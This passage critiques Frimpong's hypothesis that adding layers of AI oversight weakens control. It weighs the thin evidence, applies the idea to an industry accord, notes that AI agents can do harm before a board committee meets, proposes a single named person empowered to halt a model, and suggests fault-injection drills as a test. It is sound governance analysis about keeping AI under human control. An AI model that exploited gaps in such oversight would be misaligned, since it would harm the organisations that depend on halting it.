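Each step is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence for the hypothesis. Frimpong presents it as a theory that still needs testing and collected no new data for it. The support comes mostly from older research on bureaucracies and accidents, and from an early study by Frimpong and Botchey, who found that many AI oversight roles were advisory and short of resources. That finding shows that oversight can be weak, but not that adding it made control worse. An organisation may also add committees because its AI has become harder to control, so more committees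 and weaker control would go together even if the committees helped.

The hypothesis only partly fits the accord. The accord's signatories build their own models, so they don't have the bank's problem with suppliers. But the internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure problems get fixed, so it's unclear who would order a training run to stop. AI agents can do a lot of damage before a board committee can meet. A signatory could avoid this delay by letting one named person halt a model immediately and having the other layers review the decision afterwards.

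Extra layers also have a benefit that Frimpong gives less weight, since a second team may catch what the first one missed. A company could measure both effects by running drills with faults planted in a test system, before and after adding the new layers, and recording how many faults the staff found and how long they took to halt the model. If the staff found no more faults with the new layers and took longer to act, that would be some of the first direct evidence for the hypothesis.
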